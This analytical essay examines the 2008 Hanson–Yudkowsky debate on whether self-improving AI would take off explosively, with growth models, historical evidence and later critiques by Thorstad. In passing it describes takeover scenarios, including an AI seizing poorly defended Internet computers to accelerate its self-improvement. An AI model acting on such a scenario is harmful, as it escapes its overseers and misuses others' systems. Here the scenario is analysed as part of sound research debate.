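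This is a strong objection to the third part of Yudkowsky's scheme. A case too new to compare with past ones may also be too new for us to understand its causes. Yudkowsky partly answers this by restricting himself to lopsided conclusions, since some conclusions hold under almost any assumptions. But a forecaster still has to identify those conclusions correctly, which Phaecrinon himself says is difficult.

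Yudkowsky agreed that he had nothing like an aerospace engineer's knowledge of AI. In the comments, he listed four differences: an AI able to rewrite all of itself, thought at the speed of transistors, molecular manufacturing, and minds that build other minds with chosen motives. He thought any one of these would prevent Hanson from using the human economy to predict the next doubling time. Hanson answered that people had long been improving their means of self-improvement and making manufacturing more precise, so these were continuations of the old system. He accepted that comparisons get less useful as things differ more, but saw no sharp cutoff where they become useless.

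Hanson also took the word "surface" as a dismissal of social science. Yudkowsky denied this. He said that the economic principles were deep when applied to human economies, but that Hanson's extension of them to machines was only an analogy. As he put it, "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". He was applying the conjunction rule of probability, under which the probability that two claims are both true cannot exceed that of the less probable one.

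The rule is correct, but it applies just as much to causal arguments. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to hold, all five hold only about a third of the time. Hanson also gave causes for part of his forecast, since he expected smaller leads because information leaks more easily and economies depend more on each other. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against the predicted doubling time, for which Hanson had only the pattern, than against the prediction of moderate inequality.

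### Can a forecast without numbers be wrong?

Another reader complained that nobody can refute a forecast that has no date. If someone predicts that people will upload their minds into computers, and nobody has done so by 2060, the forecaster can say that it hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem but asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start improving itself. A third reader replied that Yudkowsky had to act on some estimate, because someone who expects this next year should behave very differently from someone who expects it in 2100. Yudkowsky did give a rough range in a 2010 discussion, saying that his probability peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, with a long tail.

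A forecast can also be wrong about direction. The Moore's law forecast would fail if superintelligent engineers were slower than human ones, but nobody can check that until such engineers exist. Yudkowsky made another forecast without numbers that readers could judge much sooner. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted on 22 June 2008, he wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the algorithm would produce intelligence. The essay defends a principle he had held since he was 15, "Simulation over similarity". A chip can add because its designer understood addition, he wrote, and it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He called it "science by voodoo doll" to build a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, and expect it to think because it resembles a brain.

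A later reader quoted the passage about neural networks and commented, "This has aged poorly". The most capable AI systems are now neural networks, and their designers cannot explain how they produce intelligent answers in the way Yudkowsky required. His principle still holds, since sharing one feature does not guarantee sharing another. But he wrongly judged the support for his conclusion to be lopsided, and the weak inside view depends on such judgments.

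Hanson wanted to test Yudkowsky's ideas against history instead of waiting for AI. He read Yudkowsky's theory of optimization as implying that capability growth sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and less with cells, sex, writing and science. In "Observing Optimization", a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky praised the attempt but thought the historical record was too indirect. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be about 9% fewer wolves, so anyone counting them would see a decline. This is also a problem for Hanson, who used population to measure human capacity over most of history.

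Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Otherwise, Hanson could not imagine how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in them. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how heavily he relied on them. He would need a close fit to the data to predict another exponential and bound its doubling time. He would need much less to say whether there should be rabbit fossils in the Precambrian, or whether self-improvement falls within "the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff".

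The question about rabbits is coarser than the one about takeoff because it depends only on the order in which animals evolved. Takeoff depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theories had "lots of parameters", including how much additional search a given increase in resources buys and how many easy improvements lie nearby. He could do without their exact values only if nearly all plausible values led to the same outcome, and he had not yet shown that they did. Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky could not debate much more until Yudkowsky made his key argument directly. Yudkowsky preferred to go through his premises in order, because he worried that people who start from a disagreement and work backward will rationalise.

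## The argument that self-improvement would accelerate

Yudkowsky laid out his premises in a series of posts that begins with "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in June 2008 and reaches its conclusion in "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December. In November, he gave a hurried preview in a comment under Hanson's "AI Go Foom". He proposed fitting curves to the history of optimization so far, then applying them to an AI that puts much of its effort into getting better at improving itself. The result, he wrote, would be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". The comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, doesn't derive this result, so the case rests on the posts.

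### The optimizer and what it optimizes

Yudkowsky used "optimization process" to mean anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly jumbled car parts would almost never form a vehicle, so whatever produces cars must be good at this kind of search. Natural selection finds organisms that reproduce well, and human thought finds designs and plans that people want.

Yudkowsky attributed the speed of an optimization process to three things. Optimization resources are what the process searches with, such as computing power or the number of animals in a breeding population. Optimization efficiency is how much search power it gets from those resources, which depends on the optimizer's design. The search neighborhood is the set of designs within reach of the current one, and progress is faster when it contains many large improvements. Extra resources may help less than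 expected. For example, he guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, and stops speeding up once every available mutation is occurring.

Yudkowsky then separated the object level, the things that improve, from the meta level, the process that improves them. In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. The evolution of a better cat does not change this cycle. Human history is similar. Each discovery opens the way to others, but the brains making the discoveries have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Science does teach people how to think, but he thought its effect on the brain was shallow. For example, the discoverer of Bayes's theorem could not rewrite himself into someone who always reasoned by it.

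Progress can still accelerate while the meta level stays the same. Yudkowsky used the term "cascade" for one improvement leading to another, as when farming led to surpluses, cities, full-time specialists and writing. An insight, such as calculus, makes many problems easier to solve. Very occasionally, an improvement changes the meta level itself. His standard example was sex, which let natural selection recombine genes from two parents.

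### Closing the loop

An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed meta level. The laws of physics would stay the same, but they don't do the optimizing. If someone asks a capable AI for a chess program, writing it is an object-level task that leaves the AI no smarter. But if someone asks for a better way to store and retrieve memories, the AI can install the answer in itself and start the next task with a better mind.

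Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings rise in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the owner uses it to buy more bonds, earnings grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, so they rise exponentially. More generally, he replaced *y = f(t)* with *dy/dt = f(y)*. He did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but he thought they showed why past trends would not continue.

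In another illustration, chip engineers run as software on the chips they design. If each doubling of speed takes 18 months of their own working time, the first takes 18 calendar months, the second takes nine, and the third takes four and a half. The total never exceeds 36 months, so in theory the chips become infinitely fast after three years. Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and used it to distinguish strong feedback from weak feedback. Giving those engineers chips six doublings ahead of their own would speed up their progress 64-fold in calendar time. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future might reduce the doubling time from 18 months to 17.

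The self-improving programs that existed in 2008 had only weak feedback. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can process its own code. In Yudkowsky's example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which lets it find a few more improvements on the next pass. It is then 24% faster, then 24.8%, and never gets past 25%. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind. It solved problems with rules of thumb, which it could also apply to its own rules, including the ones for changing rules. It won a championship in the war game *Traveller*, but its improvements eventually stopped leading to new ones, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight and was searching almost blindly.

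Hanson complained that "recursive" could mean either a loop in which each factor encourages the next or accelerating growth, and that the first does not guarantee the second. Yudkowsky answered that one could tell the difference by changing one part of the loop, for instance by giving Intel much more computing power, and seeing whether progress changed tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson did not see how to separate "tremendous" from "fractional" in a realistic model. His objection is fair, because the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is.

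### Flat or explosive

Yudkowsky took the idea of a threshold from the first nuclear reactor. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each fission led to 1.0006 further fissions, enough to double the reaction every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have levelled off. The corresponding number for an AI is how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. For the compiler it is 0.2, since each gain is a fifth the size of the one before.

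If that number never changes, Yudkowsky is right that there are only two outcomes, apart from the knife edge at exactly 1. But an AI has to find a new improvement each time, as he pointed out himself, so the number may rise or fall along the way. A simple equation allows for this. It is an illustration, not a formula from the debate:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here *I* is the AI's ability, *c* sets the basic speed, and *k* measures how strongly current ability increases the rate of improvement. The table starts with *I* = 1 and uses *c* = 0.1 per year.

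| k | Ability after 10 years | Ability after 20 years | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | roughly as the square of time |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | roughly as the tenth power of time |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | exponential |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | infinite at year 100 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | none, since it diverges at year 20 |

This equation does have a threshold. Whenever *k* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so ability rises until something outside the equation stops it. Ability also grows below the threshold. At *k* = 0.5, it keeps rising forever, though its percentage growth rate falls over time. Yudkowsky seems to have missed this when he wrote in a comment that if returns are less than linear, adding feedback makes a process slower than it was. By his own rule, though, *y* = √*t* becomes *dy/dt* = √*y*, whose solution grows with the square of time and soon overtakes the original.

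Values of *k* near 1 are also hard to tell apart for decades. After 20 years, the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by a factor of only 1.5, although one of them eventually explodes. Yudkowsky argued that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and called this an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". That is true if "gradual" means exponential forever, but a wide range of values would give people a few decades to react.

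The equation's result also depends heavily on *c*, which the argument about feedback does not specify. With *k* at 1.5, *c* would have to be 26 a year instead of 0.1 for ability to become infinite in four weeks. But if *c* were 100 a year, ability would rise about 2,600-fold in the first year even with *k* at only 0.5. An AI that thinks at the speed of transistors might therefore far outpace everyone else despite diminishing returns. This makes Yudkowsky's forecast easier to believe, but for a different reason from the one he emphasised.

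The curve becomes truly flat only if the system runs out of things to improve, a limit the equation doesn't include. This happened to the compiler, and it could also happen to a much more capable system after a long period of explosive growth.

### Evidence from the evolution of brains

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that each step of self-improvement might be much harder than the last. He answered that evolution had met no such obstacle on the way to human intelligence. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. He concluded that brains had improved at a steady or slightly rising rate under constant pressure from natural selection.

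Suppose that under constant effort, ability improves at a rate proportional to *I^q*. If *q* is 0, progress is steady, and if *q* is negative, progress slows as improvements get harder to find. If the AI supplies the effort, and that effort grows in proportion to its ability, the rate becomes proportional to *I* times *I^q*, so *k* in the equation is *q* + 1. Steady progress under evolution would then put a self-improving AI at the threshold, *k* = 1, and accelerating progress would put it above.

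The evidence for *q* is thin. Yudkowsky himself suggested that selection on the brain may have intensified over the last few million years, in which case the effort was not constant. Comparing the time between species also assumes that the steps between them were equally large, and nobody has a unit for measuring their size. There is also an observer selection effect, because only a lineage whose brains kept improving would contain anyone to study the question.

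It is also unclear whether a trend below the human level continues above it. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if the easy improvements ran out at exactly that level, because nothing in physics makes human brains special. But the human level may be special for research, because an AI that has just become as good as human researchers starts with the problems they have left unsolved, after they have made many of the easy improvements.

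Yudkowsky also argued that an AI could speed up its self-improvement by acquiring more hardware. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet or rents a large number of them. He supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. That is still much longer than weeks, but every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. He expected the real foom to begin when the AI could do AI theory as well as its programmers, though he thought it might reach that point through a cascade of improvements that started when it was much less capable.

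### Hanson's test against history

Hanson answered the June post the same day with "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism". He read Yudkowsky as ranking new dominant optimizers, such as human culture, above changes to the workings of an existing optimizer, such as sex or writing, and both above object-level inventions. Hanson thought one could check this ranking of innovations against the record.

He took five dramatic events from the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5), single cells with nuclei (1.8), sexually reproducing single cells (1.1), and many-celled animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five belonged in the middle tier and none in the top one. He admitted that the fossil record was too poor to expect a close match.

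Human history offers better evidence, and Hanson thought the theory failed there. Humans, farming and industry sped up growth by similar amounts, though only the first should count as a new optimizer. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Hanson thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had likewise appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which became possible once the economy was large and dense enough. He concluded that an AI able to change its own design would not necessarily know which changes would help.

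Yudkowsky replied that he had not been thinking of farming as a major innovation. He agreed that farming came first, saying that it supported many more people and that their surplus crops fed governments and cities, where specialists invented writing. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the meta level would speed up growth, if earlier ones had not caused the observed speedups.

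Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in November in "Observing Optimization." Besides giving the example of the wolves, he explained that he wanted to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, rather than population. Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. Sex should speed up evolution, which might produce more species, but it also makes a population share its genes, which might produce fewer. Biologists had run into similar trouble measuring progress by complexity. George Williams pointed out that the "lowly" liver fluke goes through a far more elaborate series of forms than a frog.

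In "Life's Story Continues", posted the same day, Yudkowsky rejected the ranking altogether. He wrote that changes to the meta level are rare, so the search neighborhood explains most of the historical record, and that an ordinary invention can have a huge effect by opening up new possibilities. He explained that such changes are rare because evolution cannot plan ahead, so a mutation that would speed up evolution in a thousand generations still dies out unless it helps its carriers in the next few. Hanson agreed that changes to the meta level may well be bigger than average, as long as Yudkowsky accepted that many other things matter too.

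Hanson got the better of this exchange. In June, Yudkowsky had written that a handful of meta-level improvements defined the evolutionary epochs of life on Earth, but in November he attributed most of the record to something else. This change removed some of the support for his main claim but did not refute it, because sex and writing each changed the optimizer only once. No process in Hanson's data kept redesigning itself, so the data cannot show what such a process would do.

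### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the argument into an open research problem. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets when it uses its thinking to create larger, faster or better-designed minds, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He noted that earlier models of rapid growth, including one by Hanson, covered machines that replace human labour but not minds that design smarter minds.

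The paper replaces the choice between flat and explosive with three scenarios, which Yudkowsky described as points along a spectrum. He named each one after the reactor's multiplication factor:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. A thousand times as much work might then merely double a result. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one, and chip makers would stop building factories because faster chips were hardly any more useful.
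- In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1, as he thought it had been for the world economy. AIs take over a growing share of the work and growth speeds up gradually, though the economy might eventually double every month to year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is far above 1, and an AI improves itself rapidly by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers.

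The reactor analogy also supports a distinction, missing from the 2008 posts, between improvements that take effect quickly and those that take effect after a delay. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so it doubled every two minutes. With the same factor of 1.0006 but no need to wait for the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, waiting for a new chip factory is like waiting for the delayed neutrons, while rewriting software is nearly immediate. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on whether the quick improvements are enough to sustain it on their own.

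Yudkowsky still did not expect precise predictions. He proposed that each side write down its curves for returns on investment and say which curves history has ruled out. This partly answers Hanson's complaint about untestable abstractions. But his evidence for an intelligence explosion was again mainly the evolution of human ancestors, and he called his short statement of it "incredibly oversimplified".

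### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast they would improve afterward. The hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

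Thorstad mainly criticizes the arguments of the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers's case depends on a "proportionality thesis", that a more intelligent designer can design proportionately more intelligent systems. Yudkowsky quoted a version of this thesis as the core question. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

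Bostrom's formula, which is close to Yudkowsky's scheme, divides the effort put into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom suggests several ways improvement might stay easy, such as simplifying a brain emulation, adding hardware, or letting an AI absorb the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI taking over the Internet, since an AI can do that only once.

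Thorstad also thinks that bottlenecks would slow an explosion. If nine-tenths of a computation can run arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole computation becomes at most ten times faster. This limit applies only if the slow tenth remains necessary. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium does not try to push out a control rod. That is a good reason to expect an AI to get past some bottlenecks, but not to expect it to get past all of them in a few weeks, especially where doing so requires building a factory or a power station.

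Physical limits are a weaker objection to foom. Thorstad observes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Such limits rule out infinite growth, but Yudkowsky never predicted that. He thought the limits were so far above what human brains can do that an AI could take over the world long before reaching them. Thorstad's point matters more for timing, since an AI that needs better chips has to wait for someone to make them.

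He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. The return also depends on the method. A reader remarked that people seem to improve steadily at chess with steady study, while search programs need exponentially more computation. Yudkowsky answered that the program Deep Blue was searching raw moves, while the champion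 Garry Kasparov was searching for regularities. Thorstad's figures are good evidence about adding hardware to a given kind of program, but less informative about an AI that finds better algorithms.

### When the machines do the research

Thorstad's most serious objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by using far more money and people. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty is in the problems rather than in whoever works on them.

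But falling productivity does not by itself prevent an explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity use models that already include it. In these models, each improvement makes the next one harder to find but also makes the AI a better researcher. Growth accelerates if the second effect is stronger.

The chip figures that Thorstad uses to show diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion under some assumptions. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they improved about three-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold. In the notation used above, that gives a *q* of about 0.8. If AI researchers ran on those chips, and their research effort grew in proportion to the chips' capacity, *k* would be about 1.8, well into the explosive range.

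Crop research supports the opposite conclusion. Thorstad reports that rich countries raised their spending on it by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields fell by 15%, so research productivity fell by nearly half. Unless yields nearly doubled in those twenty years, *q* was negative, and a field that got harder at this rate would have a *k* below 1 even if its researchers improved along with its products. The result depends on the field, and neither chips nor crops show how quickly AI software gets harder to improve.

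An explosion driven by software alone is the fastest case, because nobody has to build a factory first. Its obvious bottleneck is computers, which researchers need to run experiments that test new algorithms. Suppose the supply of computers is fixed and *q* is 0.8. If better thinking can fully make up for fewer experiments, effort still grows with ability, and *k* stays at *q* + 1, or 1.8. If every advance needs a fixed amount of experimentation, more thinking soon stops helping, effort levels off, and *k* falls to *q*, or 0.8.

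Cleverer researchers can probably do without some experiments but not all, which would put *k* somewhere in between. For example, if doubling ability multiplied effective research effort by only about 1.4, *k* would be 1.3. Yudkowsky's argument depends on ideas staying fairly easy to find and on thinking substituting well for experiments. He gave some evidence from evolution for the first, but hardly any for the second.

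## Tested and untested abstractions, and trust in one's own analysis

If self-improving AI is as new as its proponents believe, direct evidence about it should be scarce. In his November 2008 post *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky imagined a spirit who had watched the universe up to the appearance of the first self-copying molecule. If someone had told the spirit about squirrels, it would have thought the idea insane, because nothing like one had existed in billions of years.

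Hanson thought that people reasoning about something unfamiliar should use concepts that have already worked elsewhere, whereas Yudkowsky was using concepts of his own, such as optimization efficiency and recursion. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's concepts had worked only on human economies, and the two argued for three weeks about which fault was worse.

### The hammer and the hemlock

Yudkowsky had described the choice as one between surface analogies and causal reasoning. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that both men were using abstractions, or descriptions that keep some features of a thing and neglect the rest. He listed a dozen abstractions of a hammer. Someone calculating the energy of a blow needs only the hammer's length, the mass of its head and the percentage of energy that goes into recoil. Someone checking whether the hammer is comfortable to hold needs the handle's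 radius and friction, and how well it absorbs shock. Someone predicting when powered hammers will replace it compares the two tools' cost and weight and the human effort they take.

Hanson saw no point in calling some features deep and others shallow, because each description suits one purpose and is useless for others. He claimed that economists who study innovation and growth had already found suitable abstractions for the creation of machine minds, and that these abstractions showed it to be relevantly similar to the arrivals of humans, farming and industry.

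The next day, in "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky asked how Hanson had chosen that grouping. He gave two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to observe that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. The other is to study his biochemistry and work out that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. A chemist who knows how other organic molecules behave could do this without having seen a poisoning. Yudkowsky thought that using the single word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

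Yudkowsky also thought the hammer examples supported his side. Hanson had written that a hammer's volume and mass determine the cost of carrying it in a tool kit. Yudkowsky argued that shape matters too, as with a thin ten-foot pin, and that people correct the abstraction by picturing the causes. He added that none of Hanson's examples reached a conclusion about hammers by grouping them with other things, as Hanson had done with AI.

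Yudkowsky was right about the hammers, but the hemlock example is a problem for both men. The first prediction is reliable because many people have died of hemlock, whereas Hanson had only a handful of earlier transitions to generalize from. The chemist's prediction is reliable because chemists have studied a huge number of molecules. Causal reasoning can predict events that nobody has seen, but only if the parts involved have been studied, and Yudkowsky had no comparable body of results on how changes to a mind's design affect its abilities.

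### What a successful test proves

Hanson set out his rule in "Test Near, Apply Far", posted on 3 December. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test the markets on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and other methods to compare. Likewise, an astronomer who thinks a new kind of matter fills the voids in the distant universe should first look for it nearby. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new concepts, and that distant subjects were "just the wrong place to try new things".

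Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have followed this rule before human intelligence appeared. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

The rule is more useful for deciding what to distrust than what to believe. Most new concepts fail, so an untested one probably will too. But a concept that has passed its tests can still fail in conditions the tests didn't cover. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky mentioned industry-standard financial models that did not allow for a fall in real estate prices. Years of data from a rising market could not have exposed that flaw.

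In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky raised a further problem, which is that the same data can fit several theories. Some economists model growth by supposing that people make new ideas by combining old ones. If people combine *N* ideas three at a time, the number of combinations is

N! / (3! (N − 3)!),

which is already 161,700 for 100 ideas. The economists conclude that there are far more ideas than people to explore them, so progress depends on the number of explorers. If this fits the historical record, it supports the claim that ideas are plentiful. It does not support the story about combining, because any other theory with plentiful ideas would fit equally well.

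Moore's law has the same ambiguity. It could depend on the passage of time, on rapidly growing investment with diminishing returns, or on the amount of thinking that researchers do. All three explanations fit the past, when all the researchers had human brains, but they lead to different predictions for a future in which researchers run on the chips they design.

This is a strong reply to Hanson, since a test supports only the parts of a theory that the data could have contradicted, and all the growth data come from human economies. But it does not support Yudkowsky's own concepts. When Yudkowsky said that natural selection had not met diminishing returns on brain size, Hanson asked whether anyone had published this, since it seemed quite publishable. Yudkowsky did not know of anyone who had asked the question. He thought the comparison between human and chimpanzee brains was good enough,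 but Hanson thought it was far from sufficient.

### How much of Hanson's case had others tested?

Yudkowsky then supposed that the computers of 1970 had been powerful enough to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. He asked Hanson how this would have changed Moore's law, and which tested abstractions he would use to find out. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which used one of the simplest standard growth models. He called it an early and crude attempt.

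Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's paper assumed cheaper workers but never considered minds that think faster than people. He asked how many assumptions someone may add to a standard model before it becomes a new, untested one. Hanson replied that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought.

Yudkowsky did not think that having more researchers was interchangeable with having faster ones, because a hundred times as many people cannot do in one year what the original group could do in a hundred. With chips a hundred times faster, a company could run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many, or do any mix of the two. It would choose the best option, so it must gain at least as much as it would from the extra speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably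 treat the speed of research workers differently.

Hanson never gave the criterion Yudkowsky had asked for, though he needed one himself. The book's footnotes list his papers on machine intelligence and growth modes as unpublished manuscripts. Economists had spent decades testing the kinds of model he started from, but not necessarily what he built with them. He still had an advantage over Yudkowsky, but a smaller one than his appeal to thousands of specialists implied.

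Hanson gave a better defence in "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", where he wrote that every usable model leaves out nearly everything. Physicists treat surfaces as frictionless, and economists often assume that people live forever, know everything and make no mistakes. He was puzzled by the criticism that the agents in economic models are too human, since the usual complaint is that they are not human enough. He thought the question was always which omission would be most misleading.

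Yudkowsky answered that the worst omission was an AI's ability to enlarge and redesign its own brain. Hanson said that economists could model this as improvement in the parts of minds, which people or AIs might buy and sell. He called the questions of how easily such parts could be improved, and how much the improvements would help, "exactly the debate we've been having". The economic model can therefore fit either man's forecast, depending on the numbers used, and earlier tests on human economies cannot supply those numbers.

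### Yudkowsky's substitutes for testing

Yudkowsky admitted that leaving well-tested concepts behind made him nervous. In "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", he explained how he tried to compensate. He preferred a case with several independent reasons, any one of which would be enough, to one in which every step had to hold. He also checked whether he could shorten an argument to fit on a T-shirt, since an argument that still holds at that length probably does not depend on all its details.

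Yudkowsky's most unusual tool was the "antiprediction", a forecast that sounds bold only because people give too much attention to a narrow set of outcomes. For example, when a man was asked about his chances in a new lottery, he said they were fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. Telling him that he won't win may sound like a confident prediction, but it requires no special knowledge.

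Yudkowsky applied this to the speed of takeoff. He argued that an AI that fooms at all would probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19. At two billion operations a second, these would take about six days and 160 years. He thought a takeoff on a human timescale was unlikely because it would have to fall in the narrow range between them.

He called this a "pretty naive" version of the argument. It is weaker than the lottery example, partly because nothing makes every power of ten equally likely, as lottery organisers do with tickets. Even if they were equally likely, the answer would depend on where the range begins and ends. If an AI could plausibly need anywhere from 10^12 to 10^22 operations, the human window covers four of the ten powers of ten, or 40%. Human timescales are also less arbitrary than lottery numbers if the AI has to wait for experiments,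 factories or customers.

Yudkowsky asked himself three questions about any prediction: what he thought he knew and why, how worried he was about having to write an excuse later, and how indignant he would feel if nature ignored his argument. The first is a good question for anyone. The other two measure confidence, which is useful only if the forecaster tends to be confident about the right things. In June 2008, he was very sure that nobody would build AI without being able to explain how it produced intelligence.

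### Why disagreement seemed to need an explanation

Aumann's theorem, which had convinced Hanson and Yudkowsky that their disagreement needed explaining, dates from 1976. It makes these assumptions:

- Both people start from the same prior, meaning that they would give every possible state of the world the same probability if neither had any private information.
- Each of them applies the rules of probability perfectly to whatever he or she learns, and each knows what kinds of information the other might have received.
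- Their present estimates of some event are common knowledge. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Under these assumptions the estimates must be equal, even if the two people, Alice and Bob, have different information and never reveal it. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is *p*. Then any private information she could have that is consistent with the common knowledge must lead her to *p*. The average of her estimates over all those possibilities is therefore also *p*, and this average is the probability of the event given the common knowledge alone. By the same reasoning, Bob's estimate *q* is also the probability of the event given the common knowledge alone. They share a prior, so *p* = *q*.

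A card game shows how people might reach this point. Someone draws one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in the group 1–4 or 5–8, or is the 9. The card is a 1, so Alice says one-third and Bob says one-half. Alice learns from Bob's answer that the number is between 1 and 4. If her group were 4–6, she would now be certain that the card is a 4. When she says one-third again, Bob realises that the card is not a 4 and lowers his estimate to one-third.

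The game works because Alice and Bob each know exactly how the other's estimate depends on the other's information. Hanson and Yudkowsky knew far less about each other's estimates. Hanson could only say what Yudkowsky's probability of a sudden takeover seemed to be. On 8 December, after weeks of argument, Yudkowsky gave the wrong doubling time for Hanson's forecast. He had taken it from the 1998 paper, and he corrected it when Hanson pointed out that his own guess was a week to a month. The theorem therefore does not show that either man was irrational, even assuming they shared a prior.

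### When to keep a view that a peer rejects

Yudkowsky suspected that lasting disagreements come from causes that people cannot easily explain or do not notice. In "Is That Your True Rejection?", posted on 6 December, he described people who cited his lack of a PhD when they dismissed his ideas about AI. He doubted that this was their real reason, since nobody raised it when he wrote about human rationality. He also described Eric Drexler, who spent six years working out the technical details of his ideas about nanotechnology and got a PhD for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, this did not change the minds of the critics who had asked for details or a PhD.

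Yudkowsky thought the reasons people give in a debate may differ from the ones that moved them. Their disagreement might really come from specialised knowledge, a professional habit, an intuition that is hard to put into words, or fear of having been wrong. Hanson replied that there need not be one true objection, because an estimate can depend on many factors, including whether the person making a claim has a PhD and what people with PhDs say after reviewing it.

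In "Wrapping Up", Hanson thought a local takeoff would need many powerful insights into the design of minds in quick succession. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. When he looked at AI research himself, he saw a few recycled designs. He asked Yudkowsky what special evidence he had, if he was an outlier, and why he couldn't share it with others.

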